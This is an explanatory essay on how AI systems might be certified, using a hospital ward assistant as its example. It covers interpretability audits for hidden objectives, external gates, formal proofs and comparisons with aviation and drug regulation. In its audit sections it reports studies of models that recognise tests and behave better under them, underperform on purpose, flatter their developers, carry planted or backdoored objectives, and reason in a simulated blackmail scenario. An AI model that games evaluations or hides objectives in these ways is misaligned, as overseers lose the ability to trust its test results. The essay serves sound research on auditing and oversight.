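A sparse autoencoder can sometimes suggest a good hypothesis about a model's hidden objective, but showing that there is none would require covering every hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder can express only the features it has learned, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that the gaps in its coverage are hard to predict. If it has no feature for a hidden objective, the objective won't appear as one, however strongly it affects the model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of their types of model. One individual model, which had a bias against AI regulation, was a clear exception. Adding the sparse autoencoder raised the auditor's successes on that model from 1 run in 16 to 8, though the auditor succeeded in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools.

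### Turning activations into text

More recent tools describe an activation in ordinary language instead of using a list of features. An activation oracle is a language model that accepts another model's activations as part of its prompt. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the prompt states which layer the activations came from, includes a placeholder for each vector, and ends with a question. Researchers train the oracle on examples for which they know the answer, for instance because the activations came from a conversation with known instructions. An examiner can then ask the oracle, "Is the model hiding something from the user?"

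An oracle may reply just as fluently when it has read nothing in the activations. In one test by Fraser-Taliante and colleagues, which concerned a request about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording the question raised or lowered the oracles' scores by up to ten points.

An oracle's answers also come without a measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating it on models with a secret word trained into them. The best was to list the possible answers and have the oracle score each one, but an examiner looking for a hidden objective doesn't have such a list. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the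 oracle can put it into words. An oracle's "no" could mean either that the concept is absent or that the oracle can't express it.

A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, does not need a question. It consists of two models. One turns an activation h into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains the reasoning: nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the developers count a description as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction. Training rewards both models for reducing the squared error, and the usual score is

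share of variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstructions) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

The tools in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8, which is high for a few paragraphs of text but leaves 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. A description could omit a hidden objective that affects only a small part of the activation, and its score would be barely lower.

A description with a good score can also contain false statements. The descriptions often made false claims about the passage the model was reading, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

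Examiners can check a description in several ways. They can delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse, although this is a weak test of any single claim. They can paraphrase the text to see whether it carries a private code between the two models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. They can also edit the text, convert both versions back into activations, and add the difference to the model's activations as it runs. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-finished couplet, the model changed its rhyme about half the time. Examiners can sometimes check a description against other kinds of evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. The developers then found faulty training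 examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

These tools have also revealed things that a model didn't write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. But in a simulated blackmail scenario, the tool found fewer signs than appeared in the written reasoning. The researchers had sampled 50 tokens from replies thousands of tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion showed no trace of it. A search by this method can therefore miss even a suspicion that the model has written down.

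The most direct evidence on hidden objectives comes from a new audit of the reward-model game. Automated auditors using the new tool found the planted objective without access to the training data, which no earlier tool had reliably made possible. In a typical success, the auditor prompted the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the tool's descriptions along the reply, and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text didn't help.

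This weakens the claim that auditors need the training data, but some features of the experiment made success easier. The researchers took activations from a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had located the relevant feature there. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an examiner who knew nothing about the objective would have had no reason to prefer one layer to the other. The describing model also started as a copy of the audited model, so it inherited what that model had learned from the fake study. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges a similar difficulty, that a describer which shares its starting point with the monitored model also shares its expectations. This may not matter for finding an objective, since whatever the copy knows came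 from the audited model, but it matters a good deal for showing that the objective influenced a particular answer.

### The laboratories change course

A complete account of a model would avoid the problem of unreliable searches. If researchers could describe every component and how the components combine, their description would include any hidden objective. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued this kind of understanding, and Nanda describes the hope as reverse-engineering a model fully "so we can say for sure there's no deception there". A nearly complete account would be much less useful for ruling out a hidden objective, because the unexplained part might contain it.

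Nanda has since come to think that the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to a 2025 interview with him. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it would pursue narrower goals and judge its methods by whether they helped with a measurable task. The team did not rule out that the larger project could succeed with more time. A commenter on the announcement objected that the most important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics.

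The team's main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent, apparently because the model recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector representing "being tested" from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This very simple method overturned a result that an examiner with only the outputs might have accepted. Changing activations can also disturb a model in other ways, so the 8 per cent figure is less certain than the conclusion that 0 was too low.

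Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that outputs and written reasoning are becoming less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that incidents such as the 2026 break-ins have made it necessary to work out what a model was responding to when it acted. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone well enough that Anthropic runs monitors based on it in its live services. But the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

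Certifying that a model has no hidden objective requires a search that misses almost nothing. Monitoring is less demanding, since a monitor is useful if it catches some misconduct that other safeguards miss.

### Is internal evidence necessary anyway?

Supporters of requiring internal evidence can accept that it is unreliable and still argue that, without it, certifiers cannot show that a hidden objective is absent. Some objectives, like the unsafe policy in Liu's argument, may have no visible effect on a model's outputs for any input that examiners can produce. A search of outputs has a miss rate m of 1 for such an objective, so a clean result does not change the odds that it is present.

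That much is correct, but it doesn't show that reading activations would work. An objective that does nothing until a trigger appears may also leave no trace in the activations until then, and the examiners would have to find it in the weights. Some objectives do leave traces earlier. In the reward-model game, descriptions mentioned reward-model biases even when the question was a general one about hidden goals. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gives a reason to examine activations. By its definitions, a monitor of activations can outperform a monitor of transcripts only when the activations contain something that the input does not, such as a secret trained into the model.

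Experiments with planted behaviour support both sides, depending on what was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game in which auditors with black-box access could not identify models that underperformed on purpose. In their own experiment, black-box tools did best, but those models displayed their behaviour on at least some inputs that an auditor could find. One model gave Anthropic's researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally. No tool that used the model's internals helped the auditor discover this. The auditor succeeded in 29 of 32 runs when it had two versions of the model write the user's messages, because those versions wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic.

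The argument that internal evidence is necessary therefore holds where no feasible test would reveal the objective, and is unproven elsewhere. It is stronger if internal evidence includes training history, which helped earlier auditors of the reward-model game more than activations did. Barez and colleagues list the question of when understanding mechanisms is necessary among their field's open problems.

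A more modest reason to use internal tools is that they may catch objectives that a search of outputs misses. Suppose a search of outputs misses 42 per cent of hidden objectives and a search of activations misses 50 per cent. If their misses are independent, the two together miss 21 per cent, and a clean result from both lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10 per cent to about 2.3 per cent. If both miss the same objectives, the second search adds almost nothing. The findings on Sonnet 4.5 and on signs of test recognition that don't appear in written output suggest that the misses do differ in some cases. On the hardest models in Sheshadri and colleagues' set, however, no tool of either kind added much to plain conversation.

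A certifier could measure how often a search misses hidden objectives in the ward assistant before relying on it. Developers would plant objectives in some copies of the assistant, a different one in each, and leave other copies unchanged. Auditors would then search all the copies without knowing which had been altered. For a search that finds nothing to lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, it must miss no more than about 9 per cent of objectives, assuming no false alarms. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would require the auditors to find the objective in every one of about 33 altered copies. Lowering the probability to 0.1 per cent would require them to find it in every one of about 330.

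The result would apply to objectives like the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this kind of narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than those that arise from ordinary training. A certificate could state how many planted objectives of each kind the auditors found, and how many copies with no planted objective they wrongly flagged. It would still have to state the assumption that an objective nobody planted would be no harder to find.

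## Could the rule be checked outside the model?

A separate program could control access to the pharmacy and check every order for a signature. The ward assistant would then have no way to release an unsigned order, so the hospital could worry much less about hidden objectives. Examiners would certify the whole system against the signature rule, without needing to understand how the model reasons. This only works if a program can check the requirement.

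### Gates and validators

Startari argues that nobody can verify obedience inside a language model, and suggests checks outside it. A rule module would test the condition before the model may act, and a validator would test the output and withhold any that failed.

For the signature rule, the rule module would be a gate between the assistant and the pharmacy. The assistant could only request a release. The gate would look up the order in the hospital's database and release it if two authorised people had signed. It would have to read the record itself, because relying on the assistant's report of the signatures would provide no independent check.

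An examiner can read the code of such a gate and see which fields it uses, whereas tests alone can't show that a language model like the assistant responds only to the listed facts about an order. For the gate to work, the assistant must have no other route to the pharmacy and no permission to write in the signature fields. Each signature must also belong to one exact version of the order, or the assistant could change the dose after the doctor had signed.

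The gate enforces only its own rule. The assistant could still hold back properly signed orders, or steer doctors towards signing orders for one manufacturer's drugs.

Researchers have built gates of this kind for AI agents. In *Soteria* (2026), a language model drafts conditions from a written policy, such as requiring the agent to check, before it cancels a booking, whether the customer has already flown. A monitor then blocks any action that breaks these conditions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that such checks can raise an agent's success rate, because some of the blocked actions would have silently corrupted data that the task depended on. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), however, found no significant effect from its own gates. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the value of monitoring depends as much on what the record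 of an agent's actions contains as on what the rule language can express. If the hospital's database stored only the number of signatures, no gate could check that they came from different people.

"Is this request lawful?" is a much harder condition to check, because no database field contains the answer. Startari proposes a rule module that queries a machine-readable collection of legal rules. But a program would first have to translate a request such as "How can I manipulate accounting entries to avoid tax?" into the terms of that collection, and a program that can do this for any request is likely to be another language model. The answer may also depend on facts outside the request, such as whether the person asking is an auditor who investigates fraud.

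A validator for lawfulness would be a classifier trained on labelled examples, so examiners would have to test it much as they test the assistant. Startari suggests a trial on 10,000 lawful and unlawful prompts, in which the validator should miss fewer than 5 per cent of violations and at least 98 per cent of its flags should be correct. If half the prompts were unlawful, a validator that barely met both targets would wrongly flag about 2 per cent of the lawful ones. If only one request in 1,000 were unlawful, fewer than 5 per cent of the same validator's flags would be correct. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) mentions several enforcement systems that use a language model to evaluate some or all of their rules. A certificate for such a system should include this fact, since "rule enforcement" suggests the certainty of a database check.

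### A bound for every prompt

Some guarantees need neither a database nor a full definition of good behaviour. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that a chatbot for one subject will almost never produce text about other subjects, even if a user designs prompts to make it do so.

Let L(y|x) be the probability that a model answers prompt x with the exact text y. The model has an atomic certificate for y if

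L(y|x) ≤ ε for every possible prompt x

It has a domain certificate if the same ε works for every text in a set F of forbidden answers. To obtain such certificates, Emde and colleagues add a second, much smaller language model, the guide, which they train only on the permitted subject. The guide gives each text a probability G(y) without seeing the prompt. Their algorithm, VALID, then works as follows:

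1. The main model proposes an answer y that is N tokens long.
2. The program compares the two probabilities and accepts y only if L(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ × G(y), where the operator chooses k.
3. If it rejects the answer, the main model tries again, up to T times. After that the system declines to answer.

The bound follows almost directly from the second step. On any one attempt, the system produces y only if the main model proposes it and the program accepts it. The chance of that is either zero or L(y|x), which the test has limited to 2ᵏᴺ × G(y). With T attempts, the chance of producing y is at most T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(y). The prompt does not appear in this expression, so no wording of the prompt can raise the limit.

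Suppose k is 3, which allows a factor of 8 per token, and T is 1. If the guide assigns a probability of 0.01 to each token of a 20-token off-topic answer, the bound is (8 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²². If it assigns 0.2 to each token of a medical answer, the formula gives a number above 1, which sets no limit. The bound is much weaker for short off-topic answers, at about 0.0005 for three tokens.

The proof offers more than testing can because it makes no assumption about the main model. It holds even if that model contains a backdoor that no examiner would find. But the operator needs the main model's token probabilities, which a hospital that buys access to a chat service may not have.

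Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 184-million-parameter guide. The unrestricted model answered 73.4 per cent of a standard set of biomedical questions correctly. With ε at 10⁻⁵, the system rejected some correct answers and the score fell to 66.7 per cent. With the stricter guarantee of 10⁻¹⁰, it rejected about a third of the correct answers and the score fell to 47.7 per cent.

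The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden text separately, and there are far too many such texts to add up the limits. For example, for a service that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one answer from a forbidden list each year, Emde and colleagues recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹. That is about right for a single text. If the list held 1,000 texts, the certificate alone would allow up to about 315 such answers a year, although most texts would have much tighter individual bounds. In practice, they also have to replace the full set F with a finite sample of off-topic answers.

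The guide isn't given the prompt, so it can't check whether an answer fits the question. In Emde and colleagues' example, a tax chatbot may answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. They also acknowledge that the guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A tenfold overdose is still a medical answer, and the words that release an order are the same whether or not anyone has signed it. Domain certification could keep the ward assistant from giving tax advice, but it would not help with the signature rule.

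### Proofs about a network

Formal verification aims at a stronger result, a mathematical proof that a network's output satisfies a condition for every input in a defined region. The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single values. For instance, the two-signature neuron outputs 1 when A + B − 1.5 is above zero. If A is between 0.8 and 1, and B is between 0.9 and 1, then A + B − 1.5 is between 0.2 and 0.5. This single calculation proves that the neuron outputs 1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

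In larger networks the ranges become too wide to be useful, partly because the method doesn't track how values are related. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same number, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. A verifier can split the input range in half and treat each half separately, which narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. Further splits narrow it more, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

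An annual competition shows how far these methods have come. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The networks included these:

| Task | Parameters | Input values |
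|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| Recognising images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Recognising images with a large, older network | 138 million | about 150,000 |

In the image problems, a tool usually has to determine whether small changes to the pixels can change the label. Even this may be too hard to prove. In a separate run on six image networks, the winning tool failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. Verifiers also have bugs. One entrant in the competition gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that others can check.

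The sentence classifier comes closest to the hospital's problem. One version handles medical queries, and the other concerns whether a chatbot admits to being a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generate rewordings of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all their numbers, and use the verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, so the proof doesn't cover everything a nurse might type.

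In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verification to parts of real language models, including GPT-2 from 2019 and several models with one to two billion parameters. They wanted to bound how far sparse autoencoders and similar tools depart from the layers they describe when someone rewords a sentence. Verifiers cannot yet handle a full model of this size, so they treated each layer separately instead of carrying the set of rewordings through from the input. In GPT-2, the descriptions became less faithful in later layers. Even after special training at one layer, they could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive rewording, although the true number may be higher. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own next token in 21 per cent of sentences.

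More computing power might remove the limit on size, but a proof also needs a precisely stated property, such as "the label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 1 per cent". Nobody has an equally precise statement of what makes free-text advice to a nurse good.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Understanding how a network works can reduce the computation needed for a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the models attend much more to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most attention.

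There are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This proves an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues used part of the explanation to prove that accuracy was at least 95.3 per cent with 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer. A proof that relied on more of the explanation took about 2²¹ operations but guaranteed an accuracy of only 70.2 per cent. If the model took 20 numbers as input instead of four, there would be about 10³⁶ possible inputs, too many to try.

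The bounds weaken because no explanation accounts for everything in the network. The remainder looks like noise, but a proof has to assume its worst possible effect. If 100 unexplained terms can each shift a score by 0.01 in either direction, they will typically shift it by about 0.1 in total, but the proof must allow for 1. Gross and colleagues call this build-up of worst-case error a key obstacle to larger proofs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still describes such work as confined to small models.

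These proofs give advocates of internal evidence a good example of what it could achieve. They use an explanation of the mechanism to support a guarantee about every input in a stated population, without sampling. But the task, picking the largest number, has an exact definition, which most of an assistant's work lacks.

### Outputs that carry their own proof

Sometimes proving that one answer is right is enough, without proving anything about the model. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) points to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an unreleased OpenAI model solved. The solutions included machine-checkable proofs, which anyone can download and verify in minutes. Taylor, who runs an AI company and helped set up the US government's AI testing centre, says that engineering, biotechnology and defence lag behind.

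A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on whether the model understood the problem, guessed, or had a hidden objective. A model whose proofs failed 99 times out of 100 would still be useful, because the checker would reject the failures. People still have to read the theorem to confirm that it states what they intended, because the checker also accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement.

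The ward's dose conversions already work nearly this way. If the assistant converts 0.25 milligrams to 250 micrograms, a short program can repeat the calculation before anyone sees the answer. The hospital would then need to certify the program and the path that carries answers to it, and the assistant's error rate would affect only how often staff had to step in. The program would not check whether the doctor should have prescribed 0.25 milligrams.

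### Answering "undetermined"

Jülich's *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) proposes extending this discipline from mathematics to public life. He takes the idea from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement becomes true only when someone has constructed a proof of it. An AI system in a high-stakes field would be allowed to assert or deny a claim only if it could show a certificate that others can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it would have to answer "undetermined".

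This certificate covers a single answer, unlike the hospital's, which covers a whole system. It contains the claim, the evidence that settles it, the assumptions and scope, the dates of the records and of the system's configuration, and the sources. An auditor must be able to run the check, and the system's own assurance doesn't count. When the system abstains, it must give one of four kinds of reason: the public evidence is insufficient, the case is out of scope or its sources can't be verified, the model's calculation doesn't settle the matter, or the system ran out of computing time.

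Jülich illustrates the rule with an invented corruption scandal. A chatbot scores how strongly the public record supports the claim that a minister was corrupt, and an institution has set 0.7 as the level needed to assert it. At first the system can show only that the score lies between 0.42 and 0.81. Since 0.7 falls inside this range, the answer is "undetermined". After an official inquiry, the range is 0.76 to 0.84, so the system may assert the claim. If the inquiry had cleared the minister and the range were 0.12 to 0.29, the system could deny the claim.

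The rule for denial needs to be fixed. A score known to lie between 0.45 and 0.55 is below the 0.7 required for assertion, so the formula would return "denied" even though the evidence is only mixed. A second, lower threshold for denial would solve this.

Jülich also proves a simple result about systems that answer only yes or no. If such a system answers every question in its scope and backs each answer with a valid certificate, it is a procedure for deciding those questions. Where no such procedure exists, the system must sometimes abstain or answer without a valid certificate. The gate is such a procedure for the signature rule, and Jülich accepts that checks of registers and signed documents need no numerical proof about a model. Nobody has a procedure for deciding lawfulness in general.

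The proposal is weakest where it depends on a model's score. Jülich concedes that provable ranges become very wide in large transformers, so a strict system would abstain often. He allows statistical methods as a substitute, but those bring back assumptions about how future cases resemble past ones. Even a narrow range shows only what score the model computes, not whether that score is a good measure of corruption. Jülich accepts this, and describes the certificate as governing what a system may say rather than guaranteeing that what it says is true.

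Abstention also has drawbacks. People may turn to a chatbot that always answers, and groups poorly represented in the data may get "undetermined" more often and face delays as a result. A seller could also reduce abstentions by narrowing the declared scope. Jülich therefore wants outside auditors to be able to inspect these settings, and institutions to track who receives the abstentions.

### Writing the rule down

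Gates, proofs and Jülich's certificates all need someone to state the requirement in a form a program can check. Even a "two signatures" rule has to specify who may sign, whether the prescriber counts as one of the two, and what happens if a signer's authorisation expires before the release.

Writing such rules by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models for it. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had one model draft formal rules from written policies and agent instructions while another criticised the drafts. A conventional program then enforces the rules. On a medical benchmark for agents, these rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules.

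Coverage doesn't show that a rule means what its authors intended. A model might translate "a second signature" as "at least two signatures" without requiring that they come from different people. The rule would be consistent and the gate would enforce it perfectly, but one doctor could sign twice. Somebody who knows the ward has to read the formal version and look for cases where it fails. That is far easier than inspecting a language model, because the rule is short and each part has a defined meaning.

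Legislators often leave terms such as "reasonable" for courts to interpret case by case, so nobody can write a complete rule for lawfulness in advance. A program can still check some parts, such as whether the prescriber is registered or whether a quantity exceeds a legal maximum. The hospital could certify the gate for those checks and send the remaining doubtful requests to a pharmacist or a lawyer.

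## Do other safety-critical fields demand an account of inner workings?

Licensing boards and drug regulators approve pharmacists and medicines without a complete account of how a pharmacist thinks or how each drug works. Opponents of mandatory internal evidence often cite such cases. Supporters can cite aircraft, because examiners inspect the software that flies them. To judge these comparisons, we need to know why the evidence in each field still holds after testing ends.

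### Aircraft software

Developers of airliner software usually follow DO-178C, a set of guidelines that US and European regulators recognise. The FAA's circular *AC 20-115D* describes the guidelines as consisting of objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. Developers must produce more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) counts 66 objectives in the previous version, DO-178B, for software whose failure could be catastrophic (Level A), and 28 for software whose failure would be minor (Level D).

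Developers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. They write the tests from the requirements, run them, and then analyse which parts of the code the tests exercised. The required thoroughness of this last step, called structural coverage analysis, rises with the level, as Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, sets out:

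| Level | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|
| D | No structural coverage required |
| C | Every statement in the program |
| B | Every possible outcome of every decision |
| A | The same as B, and each condition within a decision must independently affect its outcome |

In the hospital's gate, the main decision is "release if both signatures are present". Three tests meet the Level A criterion: both signatures present, only the first missing, and only the second missing. Comparing the first test with each of the others shows that either signature alone can change the result. A decision with n conditions can need as few as n + 1 tests, although the conditions have 2ⁿ combinations. For 40 yes-or-no facts about an order, that is 41 tests instead of 1.1 trillion. So few tests are enough only because the examiners can also read the code and see how the conditions combine.

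Coverage analysis can also expose code that implements no requirement. Suppose a programmer had left in a line that releases any order marked "urgent". Tests written from the signature rule might never run that line, but the analysis would list it as unexecuted and somebody would have to explain it. The same measure is nearly useless for a language model. Every order passes through much the same multiplications, so a single test can run almost every line of the program, and anything that makes the assistant react to "urgent" is in the weights, not in the code.

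Holloway explains why the guidelines treat correct software as safe software. A separate safety analysis must first produce requirements that include everything safety depends on, so software that meets all of them is safe. The evidence therefore applies to real flights only if the requirements cover what happens in them. Rushby reports that essentially all failures of flight software come from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. When Rushby wrote, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to software. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. That fits Rushby's diagnosis, since the software did what its designers had specified.

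It is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure. Rushby's answer starts from the chance that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Leaving out some technical conditions:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, so they set the probability of imperfection to 1 and typically require enough random testing to put the probability that imperfect software fails below one in 1,000. Aircraft certifiers instead assume that imperfect software will fail, and rely on reviews, tracing and coverage to make imperfection unlikely. Rushby doubts that these methods alone can limit failures to one in a billion hours. A more plausible reading of the record is that the chance of imperfection is one in 10,000 and the chance that imperfect software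 fails is one in 1,000, which gives a combined chance of one in ten million. The extensive testing of whole aircraft supports the one in 1,000 figure.

Certifiers who can't read a program lose the benefit of the first factor in this formula. Nobody can argue from a language model's weights that it is probably perfect, so that factor stays at 1 and all the evidence has to come from testing.

Rushby also warns that nobody knows exactly how well the aircraft guidelines work, or why. Their apparent success may be partly due to the industry's habits, such as investigating every accident and changing designs slowly. The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, never software in isolation, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between systems.

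EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, told a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators that the behaviour of learned systems in aircraft may be difficult to describe fully through requirements. It wants evidence of how developers chose and labelled their data, how well the data represent the declared conditions of use, and how the system copes with disturbances. It also wants version control and monitoring in service. It asks for explanations of the system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, at a level that suits the use. Its guidance is still partly in draft. EASA suggests that AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the outputs. The ward's dose conversions would meet that condition because a short program repeats them.

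### Medicines

Regulators approve some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though researchers still debate how it works. In the United States, a new medicine needs "substantial evidence" of safety and effectiveness. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, note that this typically means large randomised trials with a main outcome fixed in advance.

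Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average in everything but the treatment, including factors nobody has thought of. A large difference in results is therefore probably due to the drug, whatever its mechanism. Applying that result to patients unlike those in the trial does take some theory. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, give weight-based dosing as a simple example:

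dose = patient's weight × dose per kilogram

If this hypothesis is right, a doctor can calculate a dose for a patient whose exact weight no one in the trial had. Such theories are incomplete, and Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that approved drugs have side effects whose causes are unknown.

Evidence gathered before approval can also miss serious harms. Thalidomide, a drug sold for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then began to demand more rigorous trials. Regulators continue to collect evidence after approval. According to *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology*, later trials and records from ordinary care have revealed many safety problems and led to some drugs being withdrawn.

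Drugs are easier to test than language models in two ways. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test, which a drug can't do. Tablets sold after a trial also contain the same compound as those tested, whereas a developer may change a model within weeks.

### AI medical devices

Regulators ask for much less evidence about the AI products that hospitals already use than about drugs, so these products are a weaker precedent than they may seem. Most reach the US market by a route called 510(k), which requires "substantial equivalence" to an existing device. The evidence for the old device is supposed to apply to the new one because the two are similar. But the old device may have reached the market by resembling a still older one, and nobody may ever have tested whether any of them helped patients.

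Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link 34 to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as survival or the ability to function. They may have missed some trials, because they found them mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, but the contrast with medicines is still very large.

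Evidence from after release is also limited. *The Open-Box Fallacy* reports that only 9.0 per cent of documents for FDA-approved AI devices contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. The figure comes from a 2024 scoping review of public summaries for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, 62 of which contained such a study. A manufacturer that ran a study but did not mention it in the summary would be counted as having none. The paper later restates the figure, slightly inaccurately, as the share of devices with a surveillance plan.

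These gaps matter because an AI device may perform less well when conditions change, such as when a hospital replaces its MRI scanner with a stronger one. Readers of the public documents often can't tell whether a device suits their patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that the demographic characteristics of study participants were not reported for 95.5 per cent of devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found many missing or misleading entries in the FDA's database of adverse events, and nothing about risks that come from unrepresentative data. A low number of reported harms is therefore weak evidence that a device is safe.

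### Licensing a use

Konrad and colleagues regard medicine's poor monitoring as a failure of the kind of regulation they favour. They accept that internal evidence can reveal faults that tests miss. The "fallacy" in their title is treating such evidence as the decisive condition for deploying a system. In their view, even a complete explanation of a model would not show that someone will notice when its performance declines, or that a patient can challenge its decisions.

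One argument for approving particular uses of a model is that its abilities vary so much between similar tasks. In a field experiment, management consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but on one complex task they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. An assistant that converts doses well may likewise give poor advice about drug interactions. Licensing or banning the model as a whole would treat both uses the same way.

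Konrad and colleagues base their second argument on the professions. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without having a theory of the surgeon's thinking. It relies on training, examinations and supervised practice, and on the power to withdraw permission if results are poor. Complaints, liability and professional discipline provide further checks. Konrad and colleagues conclude that requiring an account of a model's mechanism means applying a different standard to it, not a stricter version of the usual one.

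They propose six conditions for high-stakes uses, each of which scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the hospital has installed the gate and the program that repeats dose conversions, and has made its chief pharmacist responsible for the assistant, but has arranged no checks after launch:

| Condition | What it asks | The ward assistant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
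| Domain coverage | Does real use stay within the approved use? | Logs show that nearly all orders involve listed drugs and wards | 1 |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | A program repeats each conversion and the gate checks signatures | 1 |
| Monitoring | Would anyone detect failures and drift? | Nobody reviews the records | 0 |
| Accountability | Is a named party responsible? | The chief pharmacist | 1 |
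| Contestability | Can those affected get reasons and appeal? | Doctors and patients can have a pharmacist review any decision | 1 |
| Revocation | Are there set triggers for withdrawal, and someone to act on them? | One unsigned release suspends the assistant | 1 |

The overall result is the lowest score on any condition, min(v₁, …, v₆), which here is 0, so the hospital may not use the assistant. An average would give 0.83 and hide the problem. To fix this, pharmacists could recheck 300 randomly chosen orders each month. If they found no errors in a month, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 per cent, and the hospital could set a lower limit by checking more orders.

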